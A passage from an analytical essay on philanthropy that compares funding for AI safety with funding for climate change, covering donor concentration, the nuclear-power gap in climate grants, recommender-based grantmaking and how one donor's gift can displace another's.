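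The same fall would affect some climate donors. Bezos and Scott owe their fortunes to Amazon, Ballmer to Microsoft and Brin to Google, and all three companies have invested heavily in AI. AI safety and climate groups could therefore need replacement donors at the same time.

The harm a crash would do to AI safety depends partly on its cause. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, safety work might be less urgent. If they fell because companies had borrowed too much while their systems kept improving, the work would be just as urgent, but donors would have less money for it.

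## Judging whether more donors bring more strategies

A cause with many donors can still neglect a promising approach if the donors share a plan. Nisbet identified 2,502 climate and energy grants made by 19 American foundations between 2011 and 2015, and none of those grants promoted nuclear power. AI safety has far fewer donors, but two of the largest let a dozen outside recommenders advise on some of their grants. Looking at what donors fund and who chooses it is a better way to judge variety than counting donors.

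### A check for strategic diversity

The check has four steps:

1. List the approaches that might help, including any that no donor supports. The list should come from someone other than the donors, such as scientists who model how emissions could fall, because a list based on existing grants can't show what is missing.
2. Work out how each donor divides its money among the approaches.
3. Look for approaches that get almost nothing, and ask whether donors considered and rejected them or never looked.
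4. Count the people or committees who choose grants independently, whoever supplies the money.

Suppose a cause has $10 million and four possible approaches. In one case, ten donors give $1 million each and all follow one consultant's plan to put 80 per cent into approach A and 20 per cent into B. In the other, two donors who disagree give $5 million each. One splits their $5 million between A and B, and the other between C and D.

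| | Ten donors, one plan | Two donors who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Approach A | $8 million | $2.5 million |
| Approach B | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Approach C | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Approach D | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Effective number of donors | 10 | 2 |
| Effective number of approaches | 1.5 | 4 |
| Independent choosers | 1 | 2 |

The effective number of approaches is the same calculation as for donors, applied to each approach's share of the money.

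The consultant could have spread the money evenly over all four approaches, but the cause would still depend on one person's judgement. If each decision-maker has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing a good approach, a cause with one decision-maker will miss it 30 per cent of the time. Adding a second who decides independently reduces the chance that both dismiss it to 9 per cent. The improvement is smaller if they read the same research and trust the same experts.

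Variety can also make giving less effective. If A is the best approach, the ten donors do more good than the two who disagree. The check measures how much a cause depends on one view, but not whether that view is right.

### Shared plans in climate philanthropy

The Energy Foundation began in 1991 with large grants from the Rockefeller Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the MacArthur Foundation. The Hewlett and Packard foundations supported it later. According to Nisbet, its main job was to concentrate these donors' money on policies that favour renewable energy and energy efficiency. The foundation takes credit for renewable energy requirements in dozens of states and for launching a wind industry in the Midwest.

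Critics thought the approach was too narrow. Funders with different philosophies had handed their decisions to a single staff, who preferred business-friendly reforms to confrontation. Mark Dowie, who wrote a history of American foundations, reported allegations that the staff warned dissenting grantees they might lose their funding.

In 2006 Hewlett and several other funders hired consultants to plan for the whole field. Their report, *Design to Win* (2007), urged foundations to triple climate and energy giving from $210 million a year. The sponsors set up ClimateWorks in 2008 to help carry out the plan. By 2011 the allied foundations had given more than $368 million, mostly to promote carbon pricing and renewables. They gave little for nuclear power, grassroots organising or carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide at power stations and factories and stores it.

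The alliance's main goal in Congress was a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited national emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill failed in 2010, and critics disagreed about why. Some said funders had relied on deals with industry and neglected public pressure. Others said funders should have supported technologies that conservatives liked. A few objected to detailed planning and wanted foundations to fund a wider range of approaches. A more varied group of funders might also have lost, since the bill's opponents were well funded too, but its work would have depended less on one result.

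ClimateWorks took in $1.3 billion and the Energy Foundation $940 million in the decade from 2008, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*. The totals overlap because ClimateWorks also funded the Energy Foundation. The large foundations that funded them wanted experts to decide where the money would do the most good. Nisbet found that seven foundations had given ClimateWorks $428.4 million, but nearly 70 per cent of that came from Packard. ClimateWorks therefore had one main donor and one staff choosing grants, even though several foundations funded it.

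### What the climate foundations funded

Nisbet sorted the $556.7 million that the 19 foundations gave after the bill failed into ten uses.

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25.2% |
| Communication and mobilisation on climate change | $92.4 million | 16.6% |
| Other policies to cut emissions or adapt | $91.4 million | 16.4% |
| Farming, land and ecosystems | $72.6 million | 13.0% |
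| Limiting fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12.5% |
| Communication and mobilisation on renewable energy | $46.6 million | 8.4% |
| Public transport and cleaner vehicles | $21.0 million | 3.8% |
| Other low-carbon energy | $10.5 million | 1.9% |
| Communication and mobilisation on fracking | $9.0 million | 1.6% |
| Communication and mobilisation on the fossil fuel industry | $3.5 million | 0.6% |

The effective number of approaches is about six, or five if the four communication categories count as one. The calculation ignores approaches that received nothing, so it can make the funding look more varied than it was. Most of the $10.5 million for other low-carbon energy went towards making natural gas cleaner and safer, and only $1.3 million supported carbon capture. Park, the only foundation that made grants specifically about nuclear power, spent $175,000 opposing it.

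Broader grants may have included some nuclear work. The Clean Air Task Force, for example, received $8.5 million. Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should (at least) triple* estimates that the task force spent 10–25 per cent of its American effort on advanced nuclear power in 2022–2023. If the same was true a decade earlier, about $0.9–2.1 million of the $8.5 million paid for nuclear work, still less than 0.4 per cent of all the money.

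On other questions, the foundations differed a good deal. The next table gives the largest use that can be identified for six of them.

| Foundation | Main use | Amount | Share of its grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doris Duke | Wildlife and ecosystems | $36.7 million | 87% |
| Bloomberg | Opposing coal power | $20 million | 84% |
| Skoll Global Threats | One climate communication group | $20 million | 76% |
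| Energy Foundation | Renewable energy and efficiency, including public education | $61.0 million | 64% |
| MacArthur | Opposing coal power | $15 million | 28% |
| Kresge | Carbon-neutral cities and green local economies | $12.9 million | 19% |

Doris Duke, the Energy Foundation and Kresge all belonged to the Design to Win alliance but made very different grants. Duke spent $5.2 million protecting wildlife from renewable energy projects. Foundations also disagreed about natural gas. Hewlett and Bloomberg gave the Environmental Defense Fund $5.2 million, mainly to reduce the harm from gas drilling, while Schmidt, Park and Heinz supported campaigns to restrict or ban fracking. Hewlett also funded those campaigns.

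Nisbet credits smaller funders with much of the shift towards new strategies after 2010. More donors brought more variety in this case, but not on nuclear power.

### Whether the nuclear gap was a mistake

Gunther (2018), in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change*, blamed groupthink for foundations' lack of support for nuclear power. Nuclear plants then produced about 20 per cent of American electricity and more than half of its low-carbon electricity, and many energy experts thought they were vital. Gunther knew of only three public evaluations of a foundation's climate work, one of which became public only because WikiLeaks released hacked emails. When funders don't publish their reasoning, outsiders can't easily tell whether they rejected a strategy after considering it or overlooked it.

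A rough calculation supports Gunther. If each of the 19 foundations had independently had a one-in-five chance of making at least one nuclear grant, the chance that none did would be only 1.4 per cent. A shared attitude is a more likely explanation. However, some of the foundations specialised in subjects such as wildlife or communication and were never likely to fund nuclear power. If each foundation's chance was one in ten, the chance that none made a nuclear grant would be 14 per cent, which is much less surprising.

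The attitude might also have been correct. Founders Pledge argues that it wasn't, and attributes the gap to environmentalists' traditional discomfort with nuclear power and to worries about reputation. It adds that promising nuclear projects struggle to raise money that similar projects in other fields would get easily. But it doesn't name those projects, and it is defending its own choices, since it has given more than $10 million for nuclear work.

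Another climate funder, Giving Green, deliberately moved towards a broader portfolio. Nuclear power's share of its grants fell from 17.5 per cent of $570,000 to 1.7 per cent of $18.15 million, according to *Nuclear power advocacy an EA climate philanthropy mistake*. Those figures imply that its nuclear funding rose from about $100,000 to $309,000. A funder can therefore deliberately give nuclear power a small share, but this example does not explain why 19 foundations gave it nothing.

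### How varied the grantees were

The 20 organisations in Nisbet's table received $230.4 million, which is 41 per cent of the $556.7 million total, not more than half as Nisbet writes and Gunther repeats. The Sierra Club received $48.9 million, much of it from Bloomberg and MacArthur for its campaign against coal. Two of the 20 were intermediaries that passed money to smaller groups, so the final recipients were somewhat more varied than those in the table.

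An earlier study, *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency* (Delfin and Tang, 2007), tested the charge that foundations favoured large, moderate national groups over local and more radical ones, and found no consistent favouritism. The working paper (Delfin and Tang, 2005) covers 1,118 environmental grants, worth $266 million, that 20 California foundations made in 2000. The well-known national groups received 11 per cent of the grants and 17 per cent of the money.

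The study is weak evidence about climate strategy. Packard gave 69 per cent of the money, mainly for land and oceans. Only 36 grants, worth $3.2 million, concerned air pollution or climate change, and the national groups got 45 per cent of that money. Their average grant in this area was about twice the size of other groups'. Delfin and Tang suggest that funders wanted the national groups' technical expertise. The study puts universities, state groups and local activists into a single category, so its results show that many kinds of organisation received money but not how much their strategies differed.

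Foundations also have limited control over large grantees that can raise money elsewhere. The Natural Resources Defense Council got 16 per cent of its 2017 revenue from foundation grants and nearly 75 per cent from members, other individuals and bequests, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent*. But almost all of its foundation money was restricted to particular purposes, so funders could still influence which projects went ahead. A small group with few members would find it harder to pursue a strategy that foundations disliked.

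### The case for pooling

A shared fund saves work for donors and grantees. Nisbet describes how the Energy Foundation helped its donors avoid paying for the same thing twice and let grantees apply once instead of approaching each funder. A foundation with one climate specialist can also use the knowledge of the fund's larger staff.

Pooling money can even add variety. Menon and Dooley report that foundations often lack the staff to vet groups in unfamiliar countries, and that some boards restrict giving abroad. ClimateWorks works with regional foundations that know the local groups. A donor in California could fund more approaches through one of these foundations than by choosing grantees alone.

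A shared plan may also be right. Solar panels have become 99 per cent cheaper since the early 1990s, and *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, Nisbet's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a study that credits the kind of market-building policies foundations had long supported. Government research and Chinese overproduction also helped. Ten foundations with separate plans might have had less influence on those policies.

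Donors have to weigh these benefits against the greater harm from a single planner's mistake. They can keep many of the benefits without relying on one planner by sharing an application form and research while letting several people choose grants separately.

### How far the climate gaps have closed

Some approaches that the 19 foundations barely funded now receive substantial sums. The foundations spent about $2.5 million over five years on methane and soot, not counting some work on gas leaks. Esmaeili and colleagues count $440 million worldwide for methane and other short-lived pollutants from 2019 to 2023, making this the fastest-growing sector. Work on removing carbon dioxide from the air received $830 million, about 5 per cent of the total. None of the grants Nisbet studied had supported efforts to win federal money for such technology.

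The share of giving that goes to renewable energy and efficiency has also fallen. Clean electricity and buildings received about 15 per cent of foundation money in 2019–2023, compared with 25 per cent for renewable energy and efficiency in Nisbet's data. The two studies use different categories, and the later one covers the whole world, so only a large difference between them is meaningful. Giving for adaptation, which the Design to Win alliance had mostly left out, more than doubled in three years, according to Holder.

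Nuclear power still gets very little climate philanthropy. Founders Pledge estimates that it receives $10–20 million a year, which is 0.1–0.2 per cent of the total and at most 2.5 per cent of giving for clean electricity. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about how much of each group's budget goes to nuclear work. ClimateWorks has no separate category for nuclear power or carbon capture, so its figures can't be used to check the estimate.

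That may change because the Rockefeller Foundation and the Singapore charity Temasek Trust announced a coalition in May 2026 to increase giving for nuclear energy (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026). The announcement does not include the amount members will give, and its figure for current giving comes from Founders Pledge, one of the members.

The United States and Europe's lead over other regions in foundation money grew in 2024, even as giving for food and farming in Africa rose from $30 million to nearly $80 million.

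Existing donors, as well as new ones, widened the range of approaches. Larry Kramer, then president of Hewlett, took seriously the criticism that past climate giving had been too narrow and said the foundation was "spreading our bets". MacArthur announced in 2018 that it would support work on nuclear power and carbon capture. Existing donors can add strategies by changing their minds, although Hewlett and MacArthur took years to do so.

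### Blind spots at the largest AI safety donor

No breakdown of AI safety grants as detailed as Nisbet's has been found, so the check has to start from what funders say they support. Manifund describes these priorities:

| Funder | Stated priorities in AI |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Catastrophic risks, including new organisations and training |
| OpenAI Foundation | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, effects on young people |
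| Macroscopic | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced systems |
| Astralis Foundation | Safety work and cooperation in Asia and Europe |
| Jaan Tallinn | Restrictions such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, plus positive uses of AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | Mainly academic research |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Urgent gaps |

The list is varied, but Coefficient Giving expects to donate more than all the others combined, so its mistakes matter most. It has admitted that it was slow to act as more capable AI systems made technical safety research more valuable, and that by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making independent grants in the area.

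That fund has about one full-time employee, JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock. It made more than 150 grants between September 2023 and November 2026. One independent grantmaker with a modest budget could therefore act on an opportunity that a much larger organisation was slow to take up, though the fund was far too small to replace Coefficient.

Other gaps come from the donor rather than the advisers. For example, Good Ventures is reluctant to fund some conservative groups working on AI policy. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient would not close these gaps, because the staff have already found the work and only another donor can pay for it.

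In policy work, the donor's identity can also affect whether a strategy succeeds. Coefficient argues that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. A politician may distrust a think tank because of who pays for it, even if its research is good. Separate donors can therefore be useful even if they would choose the same grants. Coefficient says this is one reason it usually advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money.

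### Several recommenders for two donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows how a few donors can support different views. In 2026 it had two donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, and twelve part-time recommenders, two of them anonymous. The recommenders assess applications separately, and the process is meant to favour projects that at least one of them is excited about.

Suppose three recommenders score two projects out of ten. One project gets 10, 0 and 0, and the other gets 4 from everyone. A committee that averages the scores would choose the second project, by 4 to 3.3. If each recommender controls part of the budget, the first project's supporter can fund it anyway. This helps unusual ideas, but one person's bad judgement can also get a project funded.

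The fund divided its main 2026 round into three tracks with different recommenders. The Freedom and Fairness tracks let people who care most about those values make their own recommendations. The Freedom track expected to recommend $2–4 million but recommended $31.2 million, about half of the round. The Main track recommended $13.5 million and the Fairness track $8.0 million. The remaining $10.4 million came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", apparently an average of the individual views.

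The recommenders evidently had real influence, because the result was far from what the organisers expected. But the track totals do not show how different the chosen projects were, because a grant from the Freedom track could support the same kind of research as one from the Main track.

The fund also has about 40 people, called Speculators, who can make quick grants between rounds. Each has a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. A grant from any one of them guarantees the applicant entry to the next main round, so an unusual project needs only one early supporter to get that far.

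The recommenders do not have the final say. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, did not carry out some of their recommendations in 2026, and its chief executive admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, and it has withdrawn one grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. These limits may be reasonable, but they apply to every recommender.

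The company now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants, but the panel has no vote. The panel is also not entirely independent, because one of its members, FAR.AI, has received a recommendation from the fund.

The same people also appear at several AI safety funders. Zhang sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and Caleb Parikh advises it, and both are among the fifteen evaluators at Lightcone Commons. Michael Belinsky led Schmidt's AI safety programme before moving to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. People in several roles can still make good decisions, but counting each organisation as an independent decision-maker would exaggerate the variety of strategies.

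The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round was only about 3 per cent of the AI safety giving planned for 2026. If Moskovitz and Tuna used a similar method for a tenth of Coefficient's expected $1 billion, independent recommenders would influence another $100 million.

### Ties to AI companies

Donors with known links to AI companies account for about 78 per cent of the AI safety giving planned for 2026. Those links could narrow what the field funds. A successful campaign for strict limits on training new systems, for instance, might reduce the value of a donor's shares. The donor might avoid funding such work, or grantees might not propose it. Even if neither happened, lawmakers might doubt research paid for by someone with money at stake.

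There is little direct evidence that donors' financial links to AI companies determine what they support, and Tallinn is a clear counterexample. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet his priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees with the power to veto it, and off-switches.

The OpenAI Foundation has the most obvious conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on OpenAI and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI programme. None of the programme's four priorities is regulating AI companies, although its model safety grants might include some work on standards. Without a published list of these grants, outsiders cannot check whether the programme supports work that might cost OpenAI money.

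Coefficient and Good Ventures avoid one conflict of interest by donating their shares in AI safety and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. If new rules made one of these companies more valuable, the charity would gain, not Good Ventures. However, this policy does not by itself remove any financial interest Moskovitz may still have from investing in Anthropic in 2021.

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, and governments and political parties active in AI policy. This makes it a useful funder for groups that want to criticise any of them. But it also turns away some of the people most likely to become large AI safety donors, now that Anthropic's staff can sell shares. Astralis accounts for only around 5 per cent of the field's planned giving for 2026, so most grantees could not rely on funders with its rules.

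A grantee or analyst can test a donor's independence by looking for grants that would cost the donor money if they succeeded. Tallinn's support for restrictions passes that test if he still owns AI shares. The test can't be used on donors who don't publish their grants.

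## Correcting neglectedness for concentration

Private climate giving is about 21 to 33 times the AI safety total for 2025, but only 6 to 10 times what AI safety funders plan to give in 2026. Both ratios describe whole causes, so a donor choosing a project also needs to know whether Moskovitz and Tuna would have funded it anyway, which can easily halve or double the value of the gift.

### Climate giving as a multiple of AI safety giving

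Coefficient Giving calculated its 20-to-1 ratio in October 2025 by comparing $9–15 billion of climate giving in 2023 with its own estimate of AI safety giving in 2024. It did not state that estimate, but the ratio implies $450–750 million. The four funders with known figures for 2024 gave only about $245 million. Coefficient must therefore have included other donors or more of its own grants, since the $168 million recorded for it that year may leave out policy work. With the $245 million total, the ratio would have been between 37-to-1 and 61-to-1.

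The next table uses climate giving in 2024, the latest year that ClimateWorks has published, and AI safety totals based on Manifund's figures.

| AI safety total | All private climate giving ($11.7–18.4 billion) | Climate foundations only ($6 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: $566 million | 21–33 times | 11 times |
| 2026 plans: $1.85 billion | 6–10 times | 3 times |
| 2026, if several funders miss their targets: $1.35 billion | 9–14 times | 4 times |
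| 2025, without Coefficient: $157 million | 75–117 times | 38 times |
| 2026 plans, without Moskovitz and Tuna: $818 million | 14–22 times | 7 times |

The ratio compares climate giving in 2024 with AI safety giving in 2026, and climate giving may have changed in between. If it had grown by 20 per cent by 2026, the ratio for that year would be between 8 and 12. Coefficient's multi-year commitments also make AI safety giving look somewhat larger in 2026 than it would under ClimateWorks' method, which counts payments.

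The difference in scope is more serious. Over half of the climate total is a rough estimate of gifts by individuals, most of them unidentified, and Manifund makes no such estimate for AI safety. Counting only climate foundations excludes too much, because the AI figures include some very rich individuals. A like-for-like ratio is probably somewhere between the two columns.

Neglectedness should also cover all resources, including public and commercial money. Johannes Ackva, who manages the Founders Pledge climate fund, puts philanthropy at about 1/200 of all climate spending. Governments and companies pay for AI safety too. Nvidia, for example, promised British researchers computing power valued at $250 million over five years. Without a total for that spending, nobody can calculate the ratio for all resources, but climate's lead is probably much larger than in the table.

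### What the ratio without the largest donor means

AI safety funding depends heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna, as the last two rows of the table show. If they stopped giving, the 2026 ratio would rise from 6–10 to 14–22. Also removing MacKenzie Scott's $1 billion from the climate total would lower it only slightly, to 13–21.

The higher ratio, 75–117 for 2025, is a poor measure of how neglected AI safety is now, because using it would mean assuming that Coefficient's $409 million had bought nothing. The couple's money already pays researchers and has gone to many of the best projects, so a new donor has to choose from what is left.

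A donor worried about the couple leaving can include that risk in the expected total. If there were a 10 per cent chance that they would give nothing, the expected total for 2026 would be 0.9 × $1.85 billion + 0.1 × $818 million, or about $1.75 billion. The ratio would then be 7 to 11, hardly different from the original.

For groups that the couple will not fund, however, the higher ratio is more accurate. These groups can only apply for money from other donors, and they have to share it with groups that could also have applied to Coefficient.

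### How one gift displaces another

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes how spending on a programme can displace money from other sources. This displacement, which GiveWell calls "funging" (from "fungibility"), happens when one donor pays for a project and another donor spends the money it would have given to that project on something else.

Suppose a gift to a project does v units of good per dollar. With probability d, the main donor would have paid for the project anyway. In that case the gift frees the main donor's money for its next-best project, which does m units of good per dollar. The gift's expected value per dollar is:

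(1 − d)v + dm

If the project is three times as good as the main donor's next-best one, v is 3m, and the gift is worth the following amounts:

| Chance that the main donor would have paid (d) | Value of the gift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0m |
| 0.8 | 1.4m |
| 0.5 | 2.0m |
| 0.2 | 2.6m |
| 0 | 3.0m |

At d = 0.8, the donor has funded an excellent project but done only a little more good than the main donor's next-best grant would have. An excluded project, with d = 0, would be a better choice even if it were only half as good, because it would be worth 1.5m.

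A dominant donor makes work inside its scope less neglected than it looks, and work outside its scope more neglected than it looks. For example, a small AI safety group with $200,000 in the bank may seem desperate for money even though Coefficient is about to give it $1 million.

The formula needs an estimate of m. Founders Pledge models a community of donors as a single agent that has a shared budget and funds the best opportunities first, so displaced money goes to the best project still unfunded. This reasonably describes how Coefficient tries to work. Berger writes that it has historically tried to equalise the good done by an extra dollar within causes and sometimes across them. Displaced AI money could therefore go to another cause, such as global health. Little would be lost by Coefficient's standards, but a donor who cares mainly about AI safety might see almost no value in that outcome.

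Estimating d is harder. GiveWell (2024) uses a single best guess, such as 20 per cent, because it has to make decisions, but it also publishes a range. It considers displacement a major uncertainty in its work on seasonal malaria medicine. AI safety donors have less information, because the main donor's plans can change within months and many of its large grants take a while to appear in its database.

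Donors may also have reasons to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other will pay, that donor has an incentive to use the money elsewhere instead, so neither has an incentive to be honest. If they both hold back, the charity gets nothing, though each thought it was nearly certain to be funded. A small AI safety donor who assumes that Coefficient will always step in can make the same mistake.

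### Gaps inside Coefficient's scope

A project can suit Coefficient perfectly and still go unfunded. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", and identifies staff time as its main constraint. In the comments on *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient employee gave four reasons why a good group might still be short of money. They have different implications for an outside donor:

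| Reason for the gap | Likely effect of an outside gift |
|---|---|
| The group wants a wider mix of donors | It may let the group accept more from Coefficient |
| More spending would do some good, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard | It pays for something Coefficient would not, worth less than m |
| The group became able to use more money soon after its last grant | It brings money forward, perhaps by several months |
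| Coefficient has not had time to consider a renewal or expansion | It brings money forward, and may save Coefficient's staff some work |

Giving money sooner can be valuable in a field moving this fast. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A gift that let a group start hiring in January instead of September would have some value even if d were 1 in the long run.

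The staff shortage may also leave displaced money in an account for a year if Coefficient has nobody free to find the next-best project. A donor should then discount m, which makes a gift that merely replaces Coefficient's look worse.

When a grantee wants more donors, an outside gift can bring in Good Ventures money instead of displacing it. If the grantee limits Good Ventures to half its budget, as many of Coefficient's top grantees would like to do, each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to add another. That second dollar moves from a project worth m to one worth v, so the gift is worth v + (v − m), or 2v − m, which is the same formula with d = −1. If v is 3m, the gift is worth 5m, compared with 1.4m when d is 0.8. With a limit of 40 per cent, each outside dollar would allow Good Ventures to add only 67 cents, and the gift would be worth about 4.3m.

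These matches depend on Good Ventures wanting to give more than the limit allows and on the grantee being able to use the extra money well. Some grantees, such as Resolution and FAR.AI, clearly have no strict limit. A donor should ask a group whether it has turned down or postponed money from Good Ventures. If it hasn't, the match probably doesn't exist.

### Coefficient's claim of 2 to 5 times

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically offer outside donors AI safety opportunities it believed were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. A marginal grant only just meets the standard for funding, so this range is an estimate of how far an outside gift can exceed m.

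Coefficient gave four reasons. Two fit the formula well. Some excellent projects are outside Good Ventures' scope, so d is close to 0, and some grantees need a wider mix of donors, so d may be negative. The third reason, that other donors can spot what Coefficient has missed, also implies a low d, but Coefficient cannot recommend projects it has missed. The fourth, that AI safety as a whole is underfunded, cannot explain a multiple of 2 to 5, because underfunding would raise the value of Good Ventures' marginal grants as well as that of outside gifts.

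The range is at least arithmetically plausible, because a project three times as good as the marginal one gives 2m at d = 0.5 and 5m with a full match. But Coefficient published no calculation, and it has an interest in the answer. It was advising more than 20 individual AI safety donors at the time, and in the article it invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. On the other hand, a high multiple is slightly awkward to tell its largest funder, because it implies that the foundation's last dollars do much less good than other people's could.

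The claim compares opportunities that Coefficient picked for outside donors with the weakest grants that Good Ventures still makes. It doesn't imply that outside donors do better than Good Ventures on average, and Berger says that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its standard. It also doesn't apply to a donor who picks an AI safety group at random.

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) repeats the range while arguing for more large funders. He is quoting Coefficient, so this adds no independent evidence. He runs an advisory firm for major donors and a small fund of his own, and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

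A more concrete example is METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems complete complex tasks without human help. Coefficient Giving (2025) included METR in its suggestions for individual donors and noted that it was not a Coefficient grantee. The technical safety team recommended METR for some of the best research on measuring AI capabilities. METR also refuses money from AI labs, so it could rely on neither the field's largest donor nor the companies. Coefficient's own staff judged v to be high, but Coefficient itself seemed unlikely to fund METR.

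But other donors might have paid. The d in the formula should include everyone who could fill the gap, and a public recommendation makes it more likely that somebody will. The advantage of giving to METR would have shrunk for each donor as more people followed the recommendation.

### Todd's estimate for excluded groups

Benjamin Todd made a similar argument in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* in December 2024, after helping to choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. He guessed that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had had access to only about 25 per cent of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that in the fund's latest round these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups to get a grant.

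Todd's list of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding included many Republican-leaning think tanks, LessWrong and other groups in the rationalist community, outreach to high-school students, and research on digital sentience or on regulating explosive economic growth. He listed other work that it was not funding, or not funding fully:

- more than 20 think tanks outside the United States, many of which did not want to seem influenced by an American organisation;
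- political campaigns, to which foundations cannot contribute;
- nuclear security, which was less cost-effective on average than direct AI work;
- groups below the funding standard, including most "agent foundations" research, which studies the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

These reasons matter for estimating v. A legal ban on campaign gifts is no evidence about whether a campaign is worth funding, and a think tank's wish to avoid American money is little evidence about the quality of its research. But if Coefficient's staff examined a project and thought it too weak, that is some evidence that v is low, and perhaps below m. Lewars also warns that when many funders act independently, a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer. A donor who mainly funds projects that others have examined and rejected should expect to be wrong more often than one who funds projects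 excluded by a rule.

Todd's 25 per cent is close to the later figure in Manifund's table, where funders other than Coefficient supplied 28 per cent of the money in 2025. His estimate of the higher standard is harder to check, because he based it on what he saw in one grant round. As one of the people who chose the grants, he also had some reason to think well of the groups that applied. The fund published a list of groups that would have received more if it had given another $5–10 million, but Todd cautioned that it was not especially reliable, because less effort had gone into it.

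Todd's and Coefficient's figures overlap between 2 and 3, but Todd's covers only the effect of being excluded, while Coefficient's also includes matches. For groups that Good Ventures was willing to fund, Todd thought an outside donor could do only "somewhat" better than the foundation, by making those groups less dependent on it.

### What the 2026 money changes

If every funder carries out its plans, donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna will provide 44 per cent of the total, up from 28 per cent. Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation, which takes no applications for AI safety work, lowers that share to 31 per cent. If several funders miss their targets, the share is 24 per cent, about what Todd guessed in 2024.

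The effect on excluded work depends on how much of this money reaches it. Suppose excluded work makes up 20 per cent of the good opportunities in AI safety, and donors other than the couple put half their money into it. Suppose also that doubling a budget halves the value of the next dollar. The figures for 2025 treat all of Coefficient's money as the couple's.

| Case | Money for excluded work | Money for other work | Value of an extra dollar for excluded work, relative to other work |
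|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $79 million | $488 million | 1.6 times |
| 2026 plans | $409 million | $1,443 million | 0.9 times |
| 2026, if several funders miss their targets | $159 million | $1,193 million | 1.9 times |

On these assumptions, excluded work would lose its advantage if all the plans succeeded, and its advantage would grow slightly if they didn't. If excluded work made up 30 per cent of the good opportunities, the three multiples would be 2.7, 1.5 and 3.2. The 20 per cent and the half are invented, so the direction of change is more informative than the numbers.

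Some other signs suggest that the gap has narrowed. Good Ventures has reopened some of the areas it left. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders may choose groups that Coefficient could not fund with his foundation's money. Todd himself expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years. A donor in late 2026 should therefore treat 2–5 times as an older estimate and ask Coefficient or another adviser for a current one.

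Some kinds of work may have gained very little from the new money. An additional foundation, however rich, can't legally fund political campaigns either. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals it receives, and Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests, so a small group may have no access to much of the new money.

### Displacement among many climate donors

In climate philanthropy, no single donor is large enough to fill every gap, but many donors together can have the same effect. Suppose 20 foundations each have an independent 10 per cent chance of funding a project. The chance that at least one would fund it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A new donor's gift to a popular climate project may therefore displace as much money as a gift to a project that Coefficient likes. If all 20 foundations avoid a subject for the same reason, the chance that any would fund a project on it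 is close to zero.

The next use of displaced money is less predictable in climate philanthropy than in AI safety because each foundation has its own next-best project, which might be another climate grant or something in education or the arts. The value of m therefore varies between foundations, and no single adviser can say where all the money would go.

Founders Pledge looks for climate work that most climate donors skip, such as support for right-of-centre groups. As of late 2024, all right-of-centre groups working on climate and clean energy in the United States together received about $30 million a year, less than a tenth of what some individual left-of-centre groups received. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of private climate giving worldwide and about a nineteenth of the AI safety total for 2025, although the second comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets one part of climate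 philanthropy against all of AI safety philanthropy.

The fund's work on the US Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office, which lends to new energy projects, shows why such gaps might matter. When the office came under threat in 2025, most climate philanthropy was defending tax credits for mature technologies. Founders Pledge gave $1 million to DEPLOY/US to coordinate eight conservative non-profits in the office's defence, and Congress kept the office. Congress might have done so anyway, and this account comes from Founders Pledge, which was describing its own success to its donors. Still, the $1 million probably made more difference there than it would have in the much larger campaign for the tax credits.

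A funding gap can also close quickly. In 2025 Founders Pledge committed $22.8 million through DEPLOY/US, mostly to build up right-of-centre groups over several years. That is about three quarters of the $30 million a year that all such groups had been getting, so estimates based on the $30 million figure may be out of date.

Climate subfields with one large funder are more like AI safety. Breakthrough Energy was the largest funder of American policy work on energy innovation until it suddenly closed its policy programme in March 2025. A donor considering that work in February could reasonably have expected Breakthrough to pay for much of it. By April, d had dropped sharply, and Founders Pledge's $3.5 million rescue grant was worth far more than the same grant would have been two months earlier.

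### Whether totals still matter most

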